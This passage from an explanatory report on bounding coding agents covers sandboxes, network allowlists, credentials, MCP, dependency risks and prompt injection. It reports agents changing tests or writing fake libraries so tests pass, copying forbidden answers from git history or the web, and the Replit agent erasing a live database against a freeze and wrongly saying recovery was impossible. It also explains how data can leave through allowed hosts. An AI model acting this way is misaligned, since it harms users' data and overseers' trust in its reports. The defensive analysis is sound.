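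A sandbox can close this gap by making the test folder read-only, because the limit also applies to programs the agent starts. YoloFS can do the same with a read-only rule, which the agent cannot change.

Another approach lets the agent edit its copy of the tests but ignores those edits when judging the work. *ImpossibleBench* did this in its read-only condition by restoring the original tests before scoring. A company that tests finished code in a clean container can do the same by keeping the accepted tests outside the workspace. Restoring the tests does not stop the agent from writing code that recognises them, so some of the tests used to judge the work should stay hidden from it.

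Strict protection of tests can get in the way of legitimate work. An agent often needs to add a test that reproduces a bug, which it can do if existing tests are read-only but new files are allowed. Sometimes an existing test is wrong. If the date project had a test that expected the month first, the correct fix would make that test fail. The agent would then have to report the conflict and let the programmer decide, since the programmer may know whether another branch still depends on the old format.

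### The third premise, applied to files

The third premise of the argument for bounding is that nothing inside the boundary can do serious harm. For files, this requires that the agent be unable to destroy anything both valuable and irreplaceable, or to alter the files that people or programs rely on to control or judge its work.

A sandbox that limits writing to the workspace does not meet these conditions by itself. In the file study, 58% of the harmful reports with a known location involved the project itself. The sandbox would have kept that harm from spreading, but the project may have been the most valuable thing on the machine.

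Write access puts much less at risk if the agent works on a copy. The programmer can commit current work, keep the original where the agent can't write to it, and back up important files that git ignores. If the existing tests and settings are also read-only, the worst the agent can do to the files is spoil its copy, which the programmer can replace.

Staging provides similar protection without a separate copy, but only until the user commits the changes. After that, safety depends on the fourth premise, that somebody has checked what leaves the boundary. In the deployment task, the user would have had to notice the deleted source folder in the list of changes.

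Neither a copy nor staging protects a secret from being read. Leaks made up 17% of the reported harm, and no backup can reverse them, so protecting a password or a customer's data in the workspace still depends on limits on read and network access.

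## Network access and API calls

Backups and file limits protect only the machine they cover. An agent working on a disposable copy of a project can still cancel every order in a company's database if it can connect to it and has a valid credential.

An application programming interface (API) lets a program accept requests from other programs in a fixed form, and each request is an API call. Coding agents make most of their calls over HTTP, the protocol of the web. An HTTP request has a method, such as `GET` or `DELETE`, and an address, which names a host and a path on it. It also has headers, which often include a credential, and sometimes a body of data.

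### Fetching, changing and sending

In the date example, the agent made an API call when it ran `curl` to get twenty recent orders. API calls have three main uses, each with its own danger.

| Use | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch information | `GET` the twenty latest orders | Private data enters the agent's conversation |
| Change something in a remote service | `DELETE` order 5127 | A loss that restoring local files cannot repair |
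| Send data out | `POST` a log file to an outside error-tracking service | Somebody outside the company receives private data |

The HTTP method is only a rough guide to what a call does. By convention, `GET` requests only read data, but the service's developers decide what each address does. A badly designed order service might cancel an order whenever someone opens a certain link, which sends a `GET` request.

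Even a request that only reads data also sends some. If an agent searches the web for an error message that includes a customer's name and postcode, the search company receives those details, because the search text is part of the URL in the `GET` request. This disclosure is accidental, but an attacker can cause one deliberately by hiding instructions in a web page.

For tasks that run on OpenAI's servers, OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a setting that permits only `GET`, `HEAD` and `OPTIONS` requests. This setting blocks the methods that services normally use to change or delete things, and those that carry large uploads, but an agent can still put data in the URL it requests. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that an attacker can receive data through a `GET` request to a site on the allowlist.

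### How a proxy with an allowlist handles a request

Most network limits for coding agents use a proxy, a program that forwards traffic for others. In Anthropic's sandbox, for example, commands have no direct connection to the internet and can reach only a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. With such a proxy, the request for recent orders would go through these steps:

1. `curl` asks the proxy for a connection to `orders.example.com`.
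2. The proxy compares that name with its list of permitted hosts.
3. If the name is on the list, the proxy opens the connection. `curl` and the order service then set up encryption between themselves, and the proxy passes the encrypted data back and forth.
4. If the name is not on the list, the proxy refuses or asks the user. After a refusal, `curl` reports an error, which the harness passes to the model.

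OpenAI (2026) describes a version of this policy for its own staff's use of Codex. The proxy allows expected destinations, blocks certain others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It also logs these decisions so the security team can later compare a blocked request with what the user asked for. When a request from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is blocked, a warning appears in the pull request, the page where developers review a proposed change. The warning gives the address and the command that tried to contact it.

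An allowlist rule can cover more or less than its author expects. In GitHub's allowlist, a rule for `packages.contoso.corp` also permits `prod.packages.contoso.corp`, but not `artifacts.contoso.corp`. A rule for a full URL such as `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` permits that folder and everything below it, but not `project-2` on the same host.

### What the proxy cannot check

After encryption begins, an ordinary proxy can identify the host the program named and measure how much data passes through, but it cannot read the request's method, path, headers or body. A rule that lets the agent fetch orders from `orders.example.com` therefore also lets it send that host a request to delete them.

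Anthropic warns that its proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies, so code in the sandbox may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts. For stronger protection, Anthropic recommends a proxy that decrypts traffic, inspects it and encrypts it again. Such a proxy can enforce rules about methods and paths, but it also decrypts any passwords and customer records in the traffic, so it needs careful protection.

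Long or broad allowlists weaken the limit further. OpenAI offers a preset list of 71 domains that developers often need, mostly for downloading libraries and tools. The list includes `github.com`, `google.com` and `azure.com`, where the public can store their own material. Anthropic and Docker both warn that an agent could send data out through a domain as broad as `github.com`. PromptArmor makes a similar point about rules that allow all of a cloud provider's storage addresses, since an attacker can rent storage under the same domain.

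Some traffic bypasses the proxy's rules. GitHub's firewall covers only processes that Copilot starts through its shell tool, so it doesn't cover MCP servers or setup steps. OpenAI gives setup scripts full internet access and then, by default, turns it off before the agent starts. This lets a developer install what the project needs without leaving the agent online, but the agent can't look up anything it later finds it needs.

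Docker's sandbox blocks connections that don't use HTTP. This closes many routes out of the sandbox, but it would also stop a program from connecting to a remote database over the database's own protocol.

### What a credential permits

Once the proxy lets a request through to the order service, the request's credential determines what it can do there. If the agent has a token that can only read orders, the service will reject a deletion whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. The same deletion will succeed with an administrator's token, even when the sandbox works as configured.

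A credential's scope is the set of actions and data it covers. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* shows how a narrow scope can make a credential safe to expose. A company that builds agents on OpenAI's service needs a powerful key to start sessions and run models. The machine that runs the agent's code gets a different key, which can connect that machine to the service but cannot authorise any other API call. OpenAI accepts that the agent's code can read this second key and tells developers to keep the first one elsewhere.

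For other companies' services, OpenAI recommends a credential broker, which holds the secret outside the sandbox. The agent's code sends a request without the secret, and the broker adds it if the destination is approved. Storing credentials in a secrets manager doesn't give the same protection if the developer then copies them into the agent's environment.

Anthropic's cloud sandboxes use a more selective broker, a proxy that keeps users' GitHub tokens outside the sandbox. The proxy verifies the narrower credential that git sends, checks the requested operation, and attaches the real token only if the request passes. One check is that the agent is pushing to the branch configured for the session, so if the agent overlooked an instruction not to push to main, the push would fail.

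These methods limit different things and work best in combination.

| Method | What it limits | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only scope | Changes and deletions | Reading everything the credential covers |
| Scope limited to one project | Access to other projects | Any permitted action in that project |
| Short lifetime | Use of a stolen credential after it expires | Anything the agent does before then |
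| Broker outside the sandbox | Theft of the credential | Any request the broker accepts |

The protection in the last row is easy to overestimate. If a broker attaches an administrator's token to every request for the order service, the agent can't steal the token but can still delete the orders. Like Hardy's compiler, the broker then uses its own authority for whoever asks. Short token lifetimes also do little against mistakes, since a deletion may take less than a second.

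A harness can limit some API calls by matching the commands that make them. OpenAI's staff can let Codex run GitHub's command-line tool outside the sandbox, without approval, to list and view pull requests. The rule permits only those forms of the command, but the tool's credential may also permit merging or deleting.

### Services attached through MCP

Developers often connect agents to services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) instead of having them write their own requests. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of named tools. A company might build one for its order service with the tools `list_orders` and `cancel_order`.

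The harness gets the list of tools from the server and adds their names, descriptions and arguments to the model's prompt. If the model outputs a call to `list_orders`, the harness passes it to the server. The server makes the API call, usually with its own credential, and returns the result, so the agent's shell needs neither the credential nor a connection to the order service.

This arrangement can give an agent narrower permissions than the server's token allows. If the company leaves out the `cancel_order` tool, the agent cannot cancel orders through the server, even if the token would permit it. But if the server has a tool that runs any database command, the agent can do everything the token allows.

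The sandbox's network rules apply to an MCP connection only if the connection starts inside the sandbox. OpenAI distinguishes two arrangements in its service for developers:

- **Executor MCPs** connect from the environment where the agent's code runs. The developer has to add the servers they need to that environment's allowlist.
- **Remote MCPs** connect from OpenAI's own service. The environment's allowlist doesn't affect them.

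A harness on a programmer's computer may also start an MCP server as an ordinary program outside the sandbox, as Claude Code does by default. An administrator therefore has to check the MCP settings as well as the allowlist to learn what an agent can contact.

Researchers can also miss a route of this kind. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested Codex agents in containers whose proxy permitted only the sites needed to run the model, with Codex's built-in web search disabled. The agents could still retrieve web pages using a separate search tool available through Codex Apps, a feature that connects Codex to other services. Since the containers had no other way out, the searches presumably travelled over the permitted connection to the model's provider.

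Agents tried to use the search tool in only 15 of 8,424 task runs. Rodionov nevertheless excluded all five blocks of runs where this happened, whether or not the searches succeeded, and later turned off the whole feature. The case is minor, but a proxy log would probably have shown only normal traffic to the provider.

### When the answers are online

Network access can raise benchmark scores because many of the answers are public. Even an agent limited to OpenAI's preset list of allowed domains could reach the published fixes for SWE-bench issues, since the list includes `github.com`.

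Liu and Han gave agents web access in the early runs of their harness comparison. They then searched the agents' tool calls for signs that an agent had retrieved the published fix, such as a download of the project's corrected file. DeepSeek and Qwen models retrieved the fix in 312 of 439 trials, and then edited a file in 310 of those. Claude models retrieved it in 4 of 445 trials. The three families had similar opportunities, so permissions alone don't predict how often an agent will use a shortcut.

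Among scored DeepSeek and Qwen trials, 96% passed when the agent had retrieved the fix, compared with 71% when it had never used the network. This gap does not measure the benefit of access, because the agents' own behavior determined which group each trial fell into. It would overstate the benefit if agents looked up fixes more often for well-known, easy issues, and understate it if they searched mainly when stuck. Search rates may also have differed between stronger and weaker models.

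A better test runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without network access. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents program the rules of video games, does this for the 23 of its tasks that are set inside existing game projects, most of which are open source. Five combinations of model and harness attempted these tasks both ways. With network access, four of them retrieved the original project's source code, and all four solved more tasks than they did offline. The researchers read some of the logs and found agents copying the code directly.

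If network access made no difference, all four combinations would still do better online about one time in sixteen. With so few tasks, the size of any one gain is also uncertain. The copied code in the logs is stronger evidence that retrieval helped than the scores are.

Agents look for answers in other kinds of work too. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tests whether agents can update software documentation after a code change. In an earlier version, 31% of runs retrieved the pull request on which the task was based, although the researchers had disguised the project's identity. Another 6% copied from other agents' earlier attempts, which were stored on the same machine. The current version blocks network access except to the model's provider and gives each run a new container. The researchers have found no confirmed copying since.

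Cutting off the network would not have prevented that 6%, because the answers were already on the machine. Nor would it keep an agent from finding answers in a project's git history. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 runs in which agents added features to existing projects. The agents had the project's history and a network connection, and the prompt forbade them to retrieve the original implementation. A rule-based search picked out suspicious runs, which a language model then reviewed. It judged that the agent had found and used the original in 16% of all runs and in up to 40% of the runs by one model.

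Agents usually retrieved the original code from git history, but some found it in copies of the library installed on the machine, including one in the harness's own Python setup. Wang and colleagues tried hiding only the commits that contained the answer, but agents found useful code in other commits. The researchers finally removed the entire history, deleted the local copies and blocked internet access.

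Given these results, scores from runs with network access are an unreliable measure of how well an agent writes code. The results are weaker evidence on whether agents should have network access at work. A programmer whose software fails because of a known bug in a public library would want the agent to find the published fix. Liu and colleagues also consider internet access useful for writing real documentation and block it only to protect the test.

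A bug in a company's private code usually has no published fix, so the higher scores don't show that network access would help as much there. None of these experiments measured that directly. Access could still matter a great deal when the missing information is on another machine, as the London branch's second date format was.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent destroyed live data through access that its platform had given it. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application on Replit, a service that hosts the programs its agent writes. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. He reported in public posts that it then ran commands that erased the application's live database, which had records on about 1,200 executives and as many companies.

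The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling back the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said publicly that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

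Information about the case comes mainly from statements by Lemkin and Masad, but they agree on the central facts. The agent was working on a program still in development, but its database access extended to the live data, so it did not need to break out of anything. Lemkin's freeze on changes was an instruction, so nothing enforced it when the agent issued the commands.

A separate development database would have helped, because the same commands would have erased only test data. A stricter allowlist would not have blocked those commands, because the application needed to connect to its database. Lemkin could recover the data only because the agent had not destroyed an earlier state of the database. If the credential had also covered the backups, the agent's claim that recovery was impossible might have been true.

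### Credentials and the third premise

One way to test the third premise, that nothing inside the boundary can do serious harm, is to consider the most damaging call each credential allows. If any of those calls would have a serious result that nobody could reverse, the premise is false, however unlikely the call is.

The test has to include credentials that nobody meant to give the agent, such as a token in a readable configuration file or one that the agent's processes inherit from the harness. The login of a command-line tool that the agent is allowed to run outside the sandbox also counts, because the agent can use the login without reading the secret.

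Moving a credential to a broker or an MCP server puts it outside the boundary, but the agent can still request actions that use it. Safety then depends on the fourth premise, that something checks what leaves the boundary before it takes effect. Anthropic's git broker does this when it checks a push against the permitted branch. Checking only the destination is not enough unless the credential the broker adds has narrow permissions.

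An agent with a read-only credential can't delete orders, but it could still leak the customer addresses it reads if it can send data to untrusted destinations, including through its search tools and MCP servers.

For the date repair, the programmer could give the agent a token that reads only recent orders from the London branch and expires the same day. A copy of those orders with the customers' details removed would be safer still. It would contain both date formats, and the agent would need no access to the live service.

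## Loading libraries

A library is code that somebody else wrote for other programs to use, and it runs with the same permissions as the program that loads it. The risk of installing one depends on which library is actually installed, where it comes from and when its code first runs.

### One install, step by step

When the agent in the date example ran `pip install python-dateutil`, `pip` went through roughly these steps:

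1. **Name:** `pip` took the library's name from the command. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots alike, but any other difference in spelling means a different library.
2. **Registry:** `pip` asked PyPI which files it had under that name. A setting, a command option or a line in a requirements file can send `pip` to another registry or add a second one.
3. **Version:** The command didn't specify a version, so `pip` chose the newest release that works with the machine's version of Python.
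4. **Download:** `pip` fetched the file. If the project has recorded the file's hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, `pip` can confirm that the two match.
5. **Dependencies:** python-dateutil needs another library, `six`, so `pip` repeated these steps for `six`. It would have done the same for anything `six` needed.
6. **Installation:** `pip` unpacked both libraries into a folder where Python looks for them.

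The fifth step can bring in far more code than the command suggests. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites a 2019 study that found installing an average package from npm, the JavaScript registry, meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

### Installing and importing

Installing a library puts its files on the disk. Importing it loads it into a running Python program and runs its start-up code. In the date example, the import came after the installation, when the second run of `pytest` loaded `dates.py`, which now contained the line `from dateutil import parser`.

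Some libraries also run code during installation. `pip` unpacks a ready-built archive if one is available, but if the publisher offers only source code, `pip` runs the library's build script. npm packages can include scripts that run after an install, and Cargo, Rust's package manager, runs build scripts when it compiles a library. A malicious library can therefore do harm even if no program imports it, and removing it won't undo what its script did.

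A sandbox limits install scripts as it does any other process the agent starts, but those limits don't apply when the library is installed outside the sandbox. The agent added python-dateutil to the project's list of requirements, so every programmer and server that later builds the order software will install it too, often with credentials the agent never had. The fourth premise of the argument for bounding, that somebody checks what leaves the boundary, is hard to satisfy here because the reviewer sees only one new line in a requirements file, which may stand for thousands of lines of code.

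### How well agents set up projects

Setup benchmarks test whether an agent can get a project working when its libraries are missing. Results have improved quickly. *HerAgent* (2026) describes a harness built for this task and compares it with earlier ones. With the same model, OpenHands succeeded on 46.3% of SetupBench tasks and HerAgent on 70.4%. HerAgent reached 90.7% with the newer GPT-5.4, and between 80.0% and 94.0% across the four benchmarks compared.

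Research software is harder to set up. In *ResearchEnvBench* (2026), Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex met one of the benchmark's main readiness criteria for only 34.4% of projects. Another agent, NexAU, used about 20 times as many tokens and did no better. When agents were unsure what a project needed, they often installed many libraries, hoping one would help. This rarely supplied the missing part, but it made version conflicts more likely.

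These scores depend heavily on what counts as a working setup. Matter (2026) reviews the evidence in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*. One common check scans a project's code for missing libraries. In an evaluation by the developers of SetupX, another setup system, 90% of projects passed that check, but only 38% passed when the evaluators imported the libraries.

*SetupX* (2026) uses 100 Python projects, of which the researchers rated 44 easy, 37 medium and 19 hard. SetupX passed its developers' stricter verification on 92% of the projects, and Claude Code passed on 73%. On DeployBench, which tests whether an agent can run an experiment from a published paper, 102 of 181 recorded failures happened because the agent stopped too soon, after an inadequate check.

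### When the agent cannot get a library

Matter's own experiments examined what agents do when no correct setup is possible. Each of four small projects needed a package that the agent could not legitimately obtain, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a replacement for the package or changed the tests.

With no rule against this, SetupX running Qwen3.5 Plus made the tests pass in all 16 runs of the main comparison. A rule in the prompt reduced this to 15 of 24 runs. The same rule in the project's contributor guide had little effect, partly because many agents never opened it. SetupX and Repo2Run, the other harness in the study, usually reported these runs as successful.

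In a simple harness that Matter built, combining a direct rule with a clear way to stop and report the problem worked much better. Neither of two models cheated in any of 16 runs. Agents in *ImpossibleBench* also cheated less when they could refer a faulty task to a person. The same remedy took more work in the existing harnesses. Both needed a dedicated tool for reporting the problem, and Repo2Run also needed a prompt that put less emphasis on passing tests.

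Matter's study is a small student project, but it identifies a practical danger in blocking installs. If a sandbox blocks a library from being installed, the programmer may get back a project whose tests pass only because the agent wrote a fake version of the library.

### Libraries newer than the training data

Libraries change between versions, and a model's training data contains code for many versions. NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, had a function called `product` until version 2.0 removed it. A model trained on a lot of older code may still call it. Python then reports an error, which an agent that can run code has a good chance of fixing.

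*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov et al., 2026) tests how well models handle such changes, using about 125,000 questions on 29 versions of the Python libraries NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. The questions ask models to complete a function call, identify a function from its description or recall its arguments. The benchmark separates functions that stayed the same in every version from those that were changed, added or removed.

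Models did about equally well on unchanged functions in old and new versions of a library. On other functions, their accuracy fell as the versions got newer, and even the strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower than on unchanged ones. Larger Qwen models did better overall but declined in the same way. In most errors, the model named a function that existed in the library but was the wrong one.

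Telling the models which version the project used did not help. Adding a description of the required function, with its name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Some of that gain must come from telling the models what the missing call was supposed to do, which the surrounding code may not have made clear.

Models also have difficulty with version-specific code on other benchmarks. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write Python code for a stated version of a library. Leading models solved only 48 to 51% of its problems, according to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). The results cover only a few libraries and include no human scores for comparison. *When LLMs Lag Behind* also cites a study of eight Python libraries in which 25 to 38% of the relevant calls used functions that the libraries' developers had marked as outdated.

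Models are less accurate on recent library releases, but the cause is less clear. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes earlier research that linked the lower accuracy to these releases' limited coverage in training data. Cipollone and colleagues found that how close a release was to a model's training cutoff did not explain the decline. Both findings could be right because projects often upgrade slowly, so a version may be years old and still have much less public code written for it than its predecessor.

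Cipollone and colleagues tested the models without tools or extended reasoning, so their scores probably understate what an agent can do. An agent can read the installed library's source code even without network access. But they point out that an agent looks something up only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. If an outdated call still runs but gives a slightly different result, no error prompts a search, and only a good test will expose the problem. *When LLMs Lag Behind* adds that a model may not follow correct documentation that conflicts with what it learned in training.

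### Library names that do not exist

Models sometimes recommend a library that nobody has published. If an attacker registers the invented name first, anyone who follows the recommendation installs the attacker's code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack slopsquatting in April 2025. The word combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older practice of registering misspelled names.

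The first large measurement of how often models name packages that don't exist used models from 2023 and 2024. Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 answers from 16 models and found that 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Version 4 (November 2026) covers 199,840 answers to the original programming questions, half about Python and half about JavaScript. The table gives two rates because one answer can name several packages or none.

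| Model | False names, share of package mentions | Answers with at least one false name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0% | 2.2% |

These rates are close to those of the commercial models from 2024, so two years of progress made little difference. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, no longer stands out. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, partly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions.

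Earlier versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher. Churilov had compared names with lists from 2025, which lacked some newer packages, and had counted some correct code as false, such as Python programs that import `cv2`, which the `opencv-python` package provides. For version 4, Churilov checked each name against the live registries with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

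All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of them could reach users of all four companies' models. Of these names, 54 differ from a real package's name by only one character. Outsiders cannot register four of the others because an existing organisation owns their prefix.

Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 invented names in the study. One of these packages contained malware that npm later removed. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. Separately, the models recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

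Churilov had accidentally published the list of shared names in April, so the study could also test whether publication attracts attackers. In the main comparison, none of the 87 published names were registered, compared with two of 101 similar unpublished names. The groups were too small to detect an effect smaller than a rise in the registration rate from 1% to about 10%.

### From a false name to a harmful install

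If 4% of package mentions are false and a project mentions ten packages independently of one another, the chance that all ten names are real is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. The chance of at least one false name is therefore about 34%.

This overstates the risk for a typical project because false names come in clusters. In 100 projects with ten library mentions each, 40 false mentions out of 1,000 would affect about 34 projects if they were spread independently, but only 10 if each affected project had four. Projects also mention the same library repeatedly. If a project's ten mentions cover only four libraries, and each name is either right every time or wrong every time, the chance that the project contains a false name falls to about 15%.

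Churilov's figures suggest that false package mentions cluster somewhat within answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 1,098 false mentions in about 935 answers, or 1.17 per affected answer. Its answers averaged fewer than one package mention each, so independent errors would probably have fallen in the same answer less often.

The type of task makes a larger difference. Hillah and colleagues found almost no invented packages when modern code models answered realistic programming questions from a public benchmark. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested a small local model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 300 prompts. Their detector flagged package names on 0 to 10% of routine tasks and on 40 to 73% of prompts designed to elicit invented names. These figures are only a rough guide because the detector also flagged some real packages.

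When a model invents a package name, the install usually fails because the registry has no package under that name. `pip` reports that it found no match, and the harness returns the message to the model, which can search for the right name. An invented name causes harm only if someone has registered it with malicious code before the agent tries to install it.

Multiplying a 4% error rate by a 1.1% registration rate gives about one mention in 2,300. This assumes that models mention the registered names as often as the others. Most of those registrations may be harmless, but the estimate leaves out names that attackers registered before the study.

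None of these experiments measured invented names in a full coding agent, which can search a registry before installing a package. In one small check, Bagmar and Saraf gave agents a project that imported Celery, a popular Python library, but did not name the package in its documentation. All seven models worked out the correct name in every run, though a less familiar library would have been a harder test.

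*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that stops a model from writing invented package names in install commands. The program detects when the model has begun such a command and blocks any continuation that cannot lead to a name on the registry's list. This cut the rate of invented names to zero for all five models tested and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per answer. However, the program requires control over how the model generates text, which customers of a hosted model usually lack. It also permits any malicious package on the list.

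### When the setup instructions are wrong

An agent that doesn't invent a library name can still install the wrong library by following a project's own instructions, which anyone who can edit the documentation can change. Bagmar and Saraf tested this with twelve scenarios, each a working Python project with a dangerous setup step. They asked agents built from nine combinations of harness and model to read each project's files and install everything it needed. The prompt didn't mention security.

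An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the problem before installing. The table shows, for nine of the problems tested, how many of the nine combinations passed in at least 90% of runs.

| Problem in the project | Combinations that reliably caught it |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a library's name | 9 |
| Error message recommending an unrelated library | 9 |
| Plausible variant of a real library's name | 5 |
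| Second registry, presented as the source of a company library | 5 |
| Untrusted registry at an outside web address | 3 |
| Build file that changes the registry settings | 3 |
| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 1 |
| Second registry listed inside a requirements file | 1 |
| Library version with a published security flaw | 0 |

Agents were thus good at recognising wrong names but poor at recognising untrusted sources. A model can learn how to spell a famous library's name from its training data, but not which registries a particular company trusts. Many companies run their own registries, and PyTorch's developers distribute some versions through a separate registry whose address appears in over 10,000 public requirements files. An agent that rejected every unfamiliar registry would therefore fail at a lot of legitimate work.

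The same model could pass with one harness and fail with another. Claude Opus 4.8 refused the registry on the same machine in all 10 runs with Claude Code, but in only 9 of 30 with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the registry at an outside address in all 10 runs with Copilot, but in none of 10 with Claude Code.

Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to a pause before Claude Code runs a command, and the second to security guidance in Copilot's system prompt. They swapped whole harnesses, so the experiment shows that the harness matters but not which part produced each result.

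In 28 of 30 runs with Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the security flaw in an outdated library, but only after installing the library. A warning after installation is still useful for a flaw, because the programmer can change the version before anyone exploits it. It's much less useful for malicious code that has already run.

Telling agents to be careful helped only with the danger named in the prompt. A prompt about sources raised Codex's detection of the registry in the requirements file from 0% to 93%, but did not help it detect outdated versions. A prompt about versions raised Sonnet's detection of one flawed library from 2 runs in 10 to all 10.

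The study did not test people on the same projects, so it does not show that agents are worse than programmers. Most scenarios also used only one example. Bagmar and Saraf cite separate research on 117,062 changes to projects' libraries, in which agents chose a version with a known flaw 2.46% of the time and people did so 1.64% of the time.

### The litellm attack

On 24 March 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of litellm, a genuine and popular Python library that connects programs to language models. FutureSearch (2026), the company that discovered the attack, says the second malicious version, 1.82.8, appeared on PyPI at 10:52 UTC without a matching release on the project's GitHub page.

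Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that version 1.82.7 of litellm ran its malicious code only when a program imported the affected part of the library. Installing version 1.82.8 was enough to run it, because that version added a file that runs whenever Python starts. According to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026), the code stole cloud credentials, private keys for other machines, and secrets for managing servers.

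FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how Cursor, a coding tool, started an MCP server on a FutureSearch programmer's computer. The server depended on litellm without fixing its version, so the installer automatically fetched the newest one, which contained malware. The programmer noticed only because a bug in the malware created so many processes that the machine almost stopped responding.

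PyPI blocked the library within hours, but Bagmar and Saraf report more than 119,000 downloads in under three hours. The attack did not depend on a model's mistake or on instructions hidden in a file. A sandbox for the agent's shell commands would probably not have helped, because Cursor's sandbox does not cover MCP servers.

### Lockfiles, mirrors and delays

A lockfile records the exact version of every library a project uses, including dependencies of dependencies, and usually a hash of each file. An installer that follows it ignores newer releases and rejects a file whose contents have changed. A lockfile made before 24 March would have kept the MCP server on an earlier version of litellm.

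The hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the lockfile was made, not that the file was safe. A lockfile made during the attack would have pinned the malicious version. A lockfile can also keep a project on an old version with a known flaw. An agent has to change the lockfile whenever it adds a library, so somebody needs to review that change.

A private mirror is a company's own registry, which holds copies of approved libraries. A network allowlist that permits only the mirror would block outside registries, whether or not the model recognised them as untrusted. But a mirror that copies new releases automatically will also copy malicious ones. The mirror also has to replace the public registry, because `pip` gives neither registry priority and normally installs the highest version available from either.

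A mirror is also likely to lack some libraries that agents need. An agent then needs a way to request the missing library, or it may write a substitute, as Matter's agents did.

Some installers can ignore releases newer than a chosen age or date. A one-day delay would have avoided the malicious litellm versions. But a bug the attacker made by mistake exposed that attack, and a one-day delay would not help against one that takes weeks to discover. Delays also postpone security fixes, so a team needs a way to make exceptions for urgent ones.

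### Checks before an install

A harness can inspect an install command before running it. Bagmar and Saraf wrote such a check for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. It looks for misspelled names, packages that don't exist or are very new, unfamiliar registries, and versions with published flaws. If it finds a problem, it blocks the command regardless of the model's output.

The check caught ten of the eleven scenarios it covered. It missed the error message that recommended an unrelated library, because that library existed on PyPI. The models caught that message in every run but missed the flawed versions that the check found. The check falsely flagged only 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most downloaded packages.

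These results are optimistic because Bagmar and Saraf tested the check on the scenarios they had designed it for. The check reads only `pip install` commands, so it misses libraries added by other installers or build tools. A check on the complete list of packages about to be installed would cover more.

Even a complete check of names and sources would have accepted litellm in the first hours of the attack, because the name was correct, the package came from PyPI, and nobody had yet reported a problem. Hillah and colleagues similarly note that checks on the names a model writes cannot detect an attack on a dependency of a genuine library.

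### Setup with the network, work without it

By default, Codex's cloud service cuts off the network after the setup phase. Before the agent starts, OpenAI also removes any secrets that the setup script used.

This limits what a malicious library can do when the agent later imports it. The library can still change files in the workspace, but it cannot send anything out or read the secrets that OpenAI has removed. The agent also cannot install a library from an untrusted registry, because it cannot connect to one.

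The setup phase remains a gap, because any code a library runs during installation has network access and may be able to read the setup secrets. Version 1.82.8 of litellm would have been dangerous here, since it ran code whenever Python started. A lockfile with hashes is therefore especially useful in the setup script, as is limiting the secrets to those the installation requires.

An offline agent that finds it needs another library, as in the date example, has to work without it or report the need. The programmer can then check the library, add it to the setup script and restart the agent.

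## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Misleading setup instructions are one form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in the material it reads as if its user had written them. An attacker who succeeds can use whatever permissions the agent has.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

When the agent fixing the London branch's dates requested recent orders, the harness added twenty records to the conversation, each of which might include a delivery note typed by a customer. If a note had contained an instruction to the agent, the model would have received it in the same sequence of tokens as the programmer's request.

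The harness can label the records as tool output, and developers can train a model to give such output less authority. But the label is also text, and only the model's training makes it treat labeled text differently. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that models cannot reliably judge an instruction by its source.

Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, but a language model has no separate channel for data. Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

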